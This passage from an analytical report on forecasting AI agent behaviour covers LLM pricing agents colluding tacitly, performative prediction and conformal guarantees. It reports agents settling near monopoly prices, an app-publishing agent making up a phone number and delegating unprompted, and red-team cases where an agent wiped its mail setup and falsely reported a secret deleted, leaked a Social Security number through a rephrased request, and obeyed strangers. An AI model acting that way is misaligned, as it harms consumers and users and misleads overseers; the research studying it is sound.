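| Starts at 55 | 55 | 57 | 61 | 66 | 74 | 83 | 92 |
| Starts at 45 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 34 | 26 | 17 | 8 |

One platform ends up with every restaurant open to agents and the other with none. Both outcomes are equilibria, and starting shares above 50 percent form the first one's basin of attraction, while those below form the second's. The result is path-dependent, because a small early difference determines where the platform ends up. A temporary event can also have a permanent effect. If a short ban on agents pushed the share of open restaurants from 92 percent down to 45, the share would keep falling to zero after the ban ended.

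One long run can't show that another outcome was possible. A run that starts at 55 percent would reach 100 and stay there for ten thousand weeks. Lee's markets were nearly as persistent, with differences between runs accounting for 75 to 99 percent of the variation in profit. By the formula for correlated measurements, one run, however long, therefore gives at most as much information as 1.3 independent measurements.

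Testers therefore need many separate runs, some from the same starting point and some from different ones. In Lee's markets with four copies of Gemini, 4 of the 20 runs froze at an unusually high price. If that is the true frequency, a single run has an 80 percent chance of missing this outcome, and testers need 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Testers can also reset a run to an earlier point, change one thing and continue. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) did this 3,024 times with agents that set prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. When they replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by an average of about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about as much. They measured only the next price, so it isn't clear whether such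 a change would affect where prices eventually settle.

### Pricing experiments

Pricing is a good test of these ideas because economists can calculate two benchmarks for a simple market. At the competitive price, no seller can increase its profit by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible.

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market with two sellers. The algorithms weren't told to cooperate and couldn't communicate. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, which each ran until behaviour stabilized. The algorithms typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive one. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

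The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices started to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than 11 years to complete 100,000 rounds. This slowness was a strong reason to doubt that such algorithms would collude in practice.

Language models avoid that obstacle because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods and told them to maximize long-run profit. In 21 runs the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, and in another 21 they mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets of instructions, but the set that stressed profit led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. With the other set, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the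 competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, so the effect persisted after two years of progress in the models. In another variation, they told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory this should make a price cut more tempting, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

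Lee describes a related experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 decided how much of two products their firms would make. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its competitor. Without communicating, the firms divided the market, and each withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply. Competing firms would also specialize to some extent, so the division alone is weaker evidence of collusion than a high price would be.

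In Anthropic's pricing game, agents matched one another's prices to the penny even without a private channel. Anthropic calls this collusion, but all the agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and sellers with identical products and costs would also match one another in a competitive market, at a price close to 10. Distinguishing collusion from competition depends on how far above 10 the matching prices were and whether the agents punished anyone who charged less.

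### Steady, predictable and harmful

Lee's experiment shows most clearly that steady behaviour can still be bad. It used the cheapest models from four companies, each set to its lowest level of reasoning, in markets with four sellers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee tried 11 combinations of models, six of which appear below. On the profit scale, 0 is the competitive level and 100 is the monopoly level. The consumer scale is reversed.

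| Sellers | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 | Profit | Consumer benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 20 | 92 | −1 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 19 | 79 | 21 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 19 | 72 | −19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 14 | 24 | 76 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | 0 | −15 | −11 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 5 | 2 | 94 |

The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers settled in all 20 runs, and 19 ended near the monopoly profit. Its early profits also predicted its later ones almost perfectly. It would rank at or near the top on steadiness and predictability alone, yet its customers did about as badly as under a monopoly. The market with one seller of each kind rarely settled, but its customers got nearly the full benefit of competition. Unsteady markets aren't always better for customers, though. With four GPT sellers, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, which hurt the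 sellers too.

One unstable participant can prevent a market from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. A company's results might therefore never settle, even if its own agent behaves steadily.

The price at which a market settles also seems to depend on its opening prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped changing. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. This looks like path dependence, but the models also differ in other ways, so a better test would start the same models at different prices.

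In four of the runs with only Gemini sellers, prices froze at 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it wasn't one. By Lee's demand formula, each seller earned 0.034 per period. A seller that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned 0.459, more than 13 times as much. Prices would also be flat in a true equilibrium, so testers can't tell the two apart from a plot of prices. They can tell by resetting the run, changing one seller's price and checking whether it earns more, both immediately and after the others have had time to respond.

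### Collusion and real markets

Researchers disagree about whether high prices in these experiments amount to collusion. Calvano and colleagues say collusion requires rewards and punishments that make a price cut unprofitable. Lee cites other research showing that prices can also stay high because algorithms don't explore enough to discover that a cut would be profitable. Lee's own data fit that explanation fairly well for two of the models. When a competitor newly undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next period only 22 percent of the time and Claude sellers only 18 percent. Fish and colleagues found more evidence of punishment, but the average response was mild. With the instructions that stressed profit, a competitor's 10-cent price cut led to a cut of about 1 cent in the next period.

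Keppo, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that high prices harm customers whatever causes them. That is true, but the cause matters for predicting how long the prices will last. If sellers punish price cuts, prices should recover after a disturbance. If the sellers have merely stopped adjusting, a new seller that keeps undercutting them could take much of their business.

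Keppo and colleagues also give the main reason to doubt that the results carry over to real markets, where sellers differ more than in most experiments. In their tests with agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1, two agents that planned for the long term settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 percent when one agent prioritised immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data on past prices. With three long-term sellers, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level, but this fell to 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Pairing a large version of the model with a small one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's price.

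In Lee's results, too, differences between sellers didn't automatically protect customers. Averaged over all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Most effects of particular combinations were also uncertain after correction for multiple comparisons, although the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive. A regulator who encouraged sellers to use different models might therefore lower or raise prices, depending on the models.

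Field evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations, but this evidence comes from older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two stations, margins rose when both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues think pricing by language models is too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their experimental market leaves out many complications of real ones. The experiments are good evidence that language-model agents can quickly reach high prices without communicating when there are few sellers and each can see the others' prices. They are much weaker evidence about how often this will happen in markets with many different sellers, or how far prices would rise.

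## Deciding what can be forecast

After testing its agent against counterparts that respond, a company still has to decide which forecasts it can support. For the booking agent, the company might forecast a single action (the agent will request a table at nine tomorrow), a success rate (the agent will get 80 to 84 percent of the tables it requests next month), a limit on harm (no user will ever hold two tables for the same evening), or a quantity for the whole platform (5 percent of Friday tables will stay empty).

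The limit on harm may be the easiest to support, because the company can enforce it. If the harness reliably blocks any second reservation, the limit holds however restaurants and rivals react. But the block limits only the company's own agent, so the company can't use it to promise that restaurants won't overbook. Forecasting a success rate requires at least a rough rule for how restaurants and rivals respond to the agent. Whether a single action or a platform total is easier to forecast depends on how the participants influence one another.

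### Single actions and totals

Suppose each of 1,000 diners independently decides whether to eat out on Friday and has a 0.3 probability of going. The best guess about any one diner is that they will stay home, which is wrong 30 percent of the time. But the number who go out has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5, so it will be between about 270 and 330 on 19 Fridays out of 20. The total is easy to forecast because individual surprises mostly cancel out.

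Random differences between people's choices don't cancel out if people copy one another. Suppose two new restaurants start with one booking each, and every later diner picks a restaurant with a probability equal to its share of the bookings so far. Anyone who can see the bookings knows the next diner's odds exactly. Before the first diner arrives, however, every final split is equally likely, so a 95 percent forecast of the first restaurant's share would have to run from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. If 1,000 diners tossed coins instead, the forecast would run from 47 to 53 percent.

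*Predictive Analysis for Social Processes II* (2009) describes markets for popular music in these terms and assesses their predictability by examining which outcomes can be reached from the starting conditions. A later paper, *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012), suggests that early data on market share probably have predictive power. This is true of the two restaurants, because once the first has 70 of the first 100 bookings, its final share will probably be within about 9 points of 70 percent. A forecaster who can wait for 100 bookings can therefore predict the final share much more precisely than one who has to make a forecast on opening day.

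Totals may also become harder to forecast when the participants look ahead. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* simulated agents that competed for a resource and acted on predictions. Even slight foresight made the group unlikely to settle. A few agents with foresight did better than simpler competitors, but agents with more foresight got less of the resource when most of the others also had foresight. This was one simple model inspired by biology, although its designers expect the instability to be general.

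### Forecasts that change what they predict

Performative predictions change the outcomes they predict, either toward the prediction or away from it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it, which makes the forecast self-defeating. The first model would score better on a simple accuracy check, even though the second may have done more good.

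The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the 1954 argument.

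Let f be the published forecast and R(f) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f, in which case f is called a fixed point of R. The outcome can't be below the forecast at f = 0 or above it at f = 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, the two must therefore be equal for at least one f from 0 to 1.

Suppose 90 percent of the tables at popular restaurants would be taken on Friday if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 points of forecast crowding keep 6 points of diners away. Crowding is then 0.9 − 0.6f. If the platform publishes 90 percent, only 36 percent of the tables fill. The forecast comes true when

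f = 0.9 − 0.6f, so 1.6f = 0.9 and f = 0.5625.

The theorem guarantees that such a number exists but doesn't show how to find it. If crowding changes linearly with the forecast, two trials are enough. A forecast of 90 percent gives 36 percent crowding and a forecast of 30 percent gives 72, and on the line through those two points, the forecast equals the crowding at 56.25 percent. In practice the results would be noisy, and diners might trust the platform less after two bad forecasts.

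Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which don't affect the outcome. In this example, a private forecast of 90 percent would be correct. But a company can't keep its forecast private in this sense if its agents act on it. If thousands of copies of an agent avoid Friday because the company expects a crowd, they change how crowded Friday is, just as a published forecast would.

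More than one forecast can come true when the reaction to a forecast is self-fulfilling. In the earlier example, each restaurant decided whether to accept agents by copying the majority of three others. If restaurants react in the same way to a forecast that a share f of them will accept agents, the share that does is 3f² − 2f³, so forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent all come true. A platform that publishes one of these forecasts is choosing the outcome as well as predicting it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A record of correct forecasts doesn't show which of the two a platform has been doing.

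### When no single forecast comes true

The economist Brian Arthur described a case without a fixed point in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). One hundred people decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 people come. Everyone goes if they all believe a forecast below 60, and nobody goes if they all believe a forecast of 60 or more. Attendance jumps from 100 to 0 when the forecast reaches 60, so every shared forecast is wrong.

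In Arthur's simulation, people made different forecasts of attendance. Each had several rules of thumb, such as "the same as last week", and used whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged about 60. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the average without knowing who would come on a given night.

A forecaster can also get the average right by choosing the public forecast at random. If it announces 59 on 59.4 percent of nights and 60 on the others, and everyone believes it, the average forecast and the average attendance are both 59.4. But the forecast is wrong every night, by 41 people when it is 59 and by 60 people when it is 60.

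Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general result. A forecaster can learn randomized forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many subgroups, even if a small change in the forecast can make outcomes jump. The result only requires outcomes to stay within a fixed range, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. Perdomo's algorithms use checks that change gradually with the stated forecast, so they would barely distinguish a forecast of 59 from one of 60.

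Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass every such check and still be useless. Suppose a restaurant's chance of confirming a request always equals the agent's forecast, perhaps because the agent puts more effort into requests it expects to succeed. If the agent forecasts 50 percent for every restaurant, half confirm and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose a restaurant. If it forecasts 100 percent for half the restaurants and 0 for the rest, the forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and each one correctly predicts whether the restaurant will confirm.

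### Agents that predict one another

Agents on a platform also try to forecast one another. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in a game repeated forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and does what it believes is best for itself. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' forecasts of one another eventually become accurate and that their behavior approaches an equilibrium. The crucial assumption is that the players' initial beliefs give some probability to everything that can actually happen.

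Suppose a rival books at nine on odd days and at noon on even days. The booking agent initially assigns this pattern a 1 percent probability and assigns the other 99 percent to the rival choosing between the two times by a fair coin toss each day. Each day that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favor, so after ten such days the agent assigns it a probability of about 91 percent. If the initial probability had been zero, no amount of evidence would have raised it.

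In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), John Nachbar showed that in a large class of games, the two players can't both meet this condition if each has broad beliefs about the other and both consider similarly varied strategies. Suppose the rival can learn any fixed timetable but no other strategy. The booking agent's best response may be to watch the rival and adapt, which the rival can't learn because it isn't a fixed timetable. If the rival starts to consider strategies that involve watching and adapting, its own best response may become more complicated than any strategy the agent considers.

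Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that when players are uncertain about one another's payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Their forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, however long they have been learning. As an illustration, a restaurant might release one table a day, at nine or at noon, and want to keep it for people who telephone. If an agent that can check once a day learns that the restaurant favors nine, it will check at nine. The restaurant will then notice and switch to noon, so the forecast fails because the agent acted on it.

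These theorems don't contradict one another, because Kalai and Lehrer assume suitable beliefs, without explaining where they would come from, while the other two papers concern situations in which players can't have them. Prediction can still succeed under Nachbar's theorem, since two players who both expect the same convention can predict each other perfectly. Foster and Young's result covers only learning from observed actions, so it doesn't apply to an agent that can also read a platform's published rules.

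Some targets can still be forecast despite their result. In the example with one table a day, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between nine and noon will get the table half the time, whatever the restaurant does, as long as the restaurant can't foresee the toss. The agent's success rate is easy to forecast, even though neither side can predict the other's next action.

Language-model agents aren't perfectly rational, and their habits can make them easier to predict. In Lee's simulated markets, Gemini sellers seldom lowered their prices after a competitor newly undercut them. A rival could have learned this from the records without any theory of rational play, though the habit might have changed with the next model update.

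### Guarantees that hold for any reaction

Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a range that has a stated chance of containing the outcome. Suppose the company predicts how many minutes a restaurant will take to reply. It takes the 90th smallest error from its last 99 predictions and uses it as a margin on either side of the next prediction. The reply time then has at least a 90 percent chance of falling within the range, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That condition fails if restaurants start to reply more slowly because of the agent.

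Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the condition by adjusting the range after every outcome. Let α be the share of misses that the forecaster is willing to accept, such as 0.1. The method uses a working value αₜ in its place and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range, and a hit narrows it a little.

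The guarantee follows from the fact that αₜ can't drift far. Once it falls below 0, the range includes every possible outcome, so the next forecast can't miss. Once it rises above 1, the range is empty and the next forecast must miss. Since hits and misses move αₜ by fixed amounts, they have to occur in nearly the right proportion for αₜ to stay within these limits. Over T rounds, the share of misses differs from α by at most

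(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if restaurants react to every forecast. But the guarantee is weak over short periods, as the table shows for a target of 10 percent misses and one forecast a day.

| Days | Largest possible deviation, γ = 0.005 | Largest possible deviation, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No guarantee | 19 points |
| 365 | 50 points | 5.2 points |
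| 1,000 | 18 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |

With the smaller step, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, guaranteeing a miss rate within 1 percentage point of the target would take about 50 years of daily forecasts. The method usually does much better than this worst case. It performed well for all 12 stocks whose daily volatility they forecast. For Fannie Mae, it kept coverage (the share of outcomes within the forecast range) near 90 percent through the 2008 financial crisis, while a method with a fixed α failed.

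Ranges with perfect long-run coverage can still be unreliable on a particular day. Ranges that are right from Saturday to Thursday and wrong every Friday have 86 percent coverage, but they don't help someone who wants a table on Friday. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. According to the paper, the 2021 method had a similar bound only under assumptions that rarely hold in practice, such as knowing the size of the shift in advance.

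Strict control of the long-run average can also make individual forecasts worse. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies methods whose average coverage over T days must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on any sequence. If β is at most ½, a method can meet this requirement and still match ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. It uses the ordinary range and overrides it only when the average is about to break the limit. For larger β, the daily errors in coverage must add up faster on stable data. The 2021 method with a fixed step corresponds to β = 1, so its coverage keeps fluctuating from day to day even if the environment doesn't change.

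### Guarantees that survive a new version

A company that releases a new version of its agent needs to know whether a range measured with the old version still applies. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this problem for a car that plans its route around a pedestrian who reacts to it. Their method runs the current plan many times and finds the radius q around the pedestrian's predicted path that contains the real path 90 percent of the time. Before the plan changes from π to π′, it enlarges the radius to

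q + β‖π′ − π‖,

where ‖π′ − π‖ is the size of the change and β is the most that the pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change.

Suppose 90 percent of restaurants reply to version 3.1 of the booking agent within 40 minutes, and version 3.2 will send 10 percent more requests. If each additional percent delays replies by at most half a minute, replies will take at most 5 minutes longer. The company can therefore promise, before it has any data on version 3.2, that 90 percent of restaurants will reply within 45 minutes. Once it has the data, it can replace this estimate with a measurement.

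In the car simulation, when the method recalculated the radius after each change but added no margin, its coverage of the pedestrian's path dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds. With the margin, coverage stayed at the 90 percent target. In a second simulation with drones, leaving out the margin did much less harm, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions in a similar way and hardly changed their behavior.

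The method depends on finding a β that covers how strongly the environment reacts. How fast a pedestrian can move limits their reaction, but a restaurant has no comparable limit, and a platform that suspends accounts above a request limit reacts too abruptly for any useful β to cover. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also assume that the first plan is already safe. Most of the related work comes from robotics too. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset for each new policy, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets several agents calculate the margin together. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old data to account for the change of policy.

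Another approach is to give a guarantee only for behavior once it has settled. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin at which other agents' behavior no longer shifts. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, calculate how much data such a guarantee requires. They measure the strength of the reaction with a number L, which plays much the same role as ε in the theory of retraining. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much.

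The extra data are needed because feedback magnifies small errors. In the coin example, retraining settled at μ/(1 − ε). With L = 0.9 in place of ε, an error of 1 point in estimating μ becomes an error of 10 points in the settled prediction. In simulations with L up to 0.7, the number of observations needed was about 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which is roughly 200 without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5, a less than fourfold increase.

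If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every possible environment unless the range it predicts sometimes includes every outcome. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this with two environments that look almost the same in any limited sample but settle at opposite extremes. A particular platform that reacts strongly may still be predictable, for instance if its rules are public. L also depends on how the forecaster measures the distance between two models, so a company has to choose that measure before it can compare its L with 1.

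### Forecasting and taking part

Trivedi and colleagues argue that modeling how others will adapt can't replace working out an arrangement with them. They say the modeling itself will fail for three reasons: there are no past data on what happens when a new system operates at scale among agents that know about it, others react to the forecasts, and there are too many possible combinations of behavior to model. They point out that decades of increasingly sophisticated work haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts of financial markets, and they expect the same difficulty wherever agents respond to one another's predictions.

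One reply is that many users need only a modest forecast that the company updates often. When the booking agent's success rate was falling from 95 percent toward 82, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each week, relying on the original test would eventually have produced an error of 13 points. A forecast that each week would match the one before would never have been wrong by more than about 3 points. The company could use such a forecast to decide how many people its telephone team needs.

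The choice of target also weakens the argument that there are too many combinations to forecast. If 20 restaurants each have 3 possible policies, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, but a forecaster who only needs to know how many restaurants will hold back tables has 21 possible answers. Similarly, Gibbs and Candès gave useful ranges for the next day's volatility in markets whose long-range movements nobody can reliably forecast. That evidence is limited, though, because nobody was trading on those ranges.

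Frequent updates help least with sudden changes. If the platform suspends the agent's account, last week's success rate of 82 percent does not help predict this week's rate of zero. Updates also poorly predict the results of the first release at a much larger scale, and they come too late if the release itself pushes the platform into a worse equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues are more persuasive about these cases than about next week's success rate. They themselves expect current methods to remain effective in narrow domains.

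Their other objection, which would apply even to perfect forecasts, is that people affected by an important decision need a way to contest it. Without one, they may resist or withdraw. A company might correctly predict that restaurants will put up with 30 automated calls a day, but that doesn't mean the restaurants have agreed to them.

Taking part can also make forecasting easier, because an agreement provides information that past behavior doesn't. The company could offer to limit its agent's requests if the platform promises 30 days' notice before restricting agents. As long as the platform keeps its promise, the company can forecast next week's success rate without guessing whether a ban is coming.

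## Testing and releasing an agent on a live platform

A company can fully check its forecasts only by running the agent on the real platform. A live test includes things that nobody thought to simulate, such as a restaurant manager who hangs up on synthetic voices or a rival that changes tactics during the trial. But testers can't reset the platform between runs or stop unrelated changes from affecting the result. Unlike in a simulation, the agent's mistakes can also harm other people. For example, a duplicate reservation can leave another diner without a table.

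### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe a growing class of tests on long, messy, real tasks. They use five criteria to decide whether a test belongs to it:

- It takes place in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
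- There are few enough tasks for testers to study each one closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- Testers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs, not by a single score.

No criterion is decisive. An attempt by Claude to play through a Pokémon game qualifies, for example, although the game is a closed environment.

For their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy to focus on how the agent handled certificates, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25, and the rest was spent on having the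 agent repeatedly check whether Apple had reached a decision. People had to step in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's policies or a software crash, and the fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of credentials the team had already supplied.

The agent got the app published, but that result alone doesn't show how the agent behaved or whether the app fully works. The logs show that it made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. During the long wait, it also started delegating the status checks to other agents, which cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour, although nobody had told it to save money. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing.

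One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a 5 percent success rate has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on its first try, so the 95 percent lower confidence limit on the success rate is 5 percent. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation because they want early warning of what agents can do under favorable conditions. The trial also shows little about how the agent handles opposition, because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections.

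They also admit that results from the same evaluation become less comparable as the internet changes, because an agent with web access may look up the solution to a task instead of working it out, and the amount it can look up keeps growing. Their own logs are public, so a later agent could read how the first one got its app approved. Apple's review process may change too. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. If Apple tightens its checks in response, even a better agent could do worse in a repeat of the trial. Rerunning the old agent alongside the new one would make the comparison fairer, but only if the old model is still available.

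### What case studies can establish about frequency

Unlike the App Store trial, which aimed for a success, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a deliberate search for failures. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents that had their own email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. The paper presents eleven case studies.

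In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent told it a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email that contained it. Two agents that had instructions to answer each other's messages kept replying for about an hour, and one set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely.

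Case studies like those by Shapira and colleagues are useful for checking absolute limits such as "the agent never shares a user's messages with strangers", because a single case is enough to refute a claim that a failure never happens. The researchers weren't trying to estimate failure rates. Their cases don't show how often a failure happens, because nobody counted all the attempts and the researchers chose which incidents to write up.

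Suppose the twenty researchers each made 50 attempts to extract private emails. If each attempt had a 0.3 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A write-up of one successful attempt would therefore be almost as likely if one attempt in 300 succeeded as if half of them did. A company worried about attackers who can keep trying should plan for the 95 percent. For ordinary users, who don't rephrase a request until the agent complies, the relevant figure is 0.3 percent, and even that may be too high. The setup also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, which goes against the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents.

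Some of the cases show roughly how often a behavior occurs. The agents carried out most requests from non-owners, which suggests that obeying strangers was common in this setup. To measure a rate properly, testers can repeat a case many times, for example by sending the same request for a full email to 300 fresh copies of the agent and counting how many disclose the number.

### Platforms full of agents

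Researchers can also watch agents that other people have released. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its millions of posts are public, so researchers can easily calculate how often a behavior appears. It is much harder to tell whether the behavior is the agent's or a person's, because a person may have dictated the post or left the agent running on its own.

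An early study, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues), treated Moltbook as entirely non-human and reported that 27,269 agents developed governance structures and tribal identities within nine days. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from those steered by people by looking at when accounts posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. If an agent's gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, its coefficient is 0.25. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

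Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena, including a crustacean-themed religion and manifestos against humanity, started with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts that probably had one operator wrote roughly a third of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on a single day. An average over all comments would largely reflect that operator's scripts.

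The method is clever, but its validation is weak. Li had no posts of known origin to check it against, and 82 percent of accounts had posted too seldom to classify. The main check is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every account had to log in again. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, because 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Elsewhere, Li explains a high share of autonomous accounts in the days after the restart by saying the opposite, that they resumed before people did. A shutdown can also distort the measure. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, 20 times before a 48-hour gap and 20 times after it, and the gap counts as an ordinary interval, its coefficient of variation is about 1.4, so it would look human-influenced even though no one had intervened.

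An agent that posts at regular times is still influenced by its owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter/X posts, using 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled random users, even when the owner hadn't written a public description for the agent. Luo and colleagues argue that the influence must run from owner to agent because the owners' posts came first. But they collected each owner's most recent posts without excluding those written after the agent appeared, so some of the posts may have come later.

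*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study, covering 13.5 million posts and comments over almost five months. It followed 30,076 regularly active agents. Over time, each agent's output became less varied, and agents became slightly more similar to one another. Lai and colleagues also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of the more original agents tended to supply broader material and revise it when the output became repetitive, but stepping in more often wasn't enough by itself. The study didn't assign these habits at random, so the agents' originality may have other causes. The fall in variety could also reflect new model versions or bored owners, as well as the agents' effect on one another.

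The safest conclusions are about the text that accounts post. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) didn't verify that the accounts were non-human, and it limits its findings to output that looks agent-like. A reliability claim should therefore include the agent's owner among its stated conditions. A booking agent that has spent months with a fussy user may search and negotiate differently from a fresh copy of the same version, so a trial with the company's own staff might not predict how it does for everyone else.

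### Why an ordinary randomized comparison misleads

A company that controls who gets its agent can run an experiment instead of just observing. The usual method is to give a new version to a random half of users and compare the two halves. This works if one user's version doesn't affect another user's result. Statisticians call such an effect interference.

Suppose 200 users each want one of 100 tables on a Friday. With the old agent, half of them get one. The company gives a faster agent to 100 users at random, and they get 70 of the tables, while the other 100 users get 30. The new agent appears to raise the success rate by 40 percentage points, so the company gives it to everyone. Now 200 equally fast agents compete for 100 tables, and the success rate is 50 percent, as it was before the test.

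The random assignment worked, in that the two groups of users were alike. But the group with the old agent no longer showed what would have happened without the new one, because it had lost 20 tables to the other group. The 40 points correctly measure how much better off a user is with the new agent while half the users still have the old one. The company needed the total effect of release,

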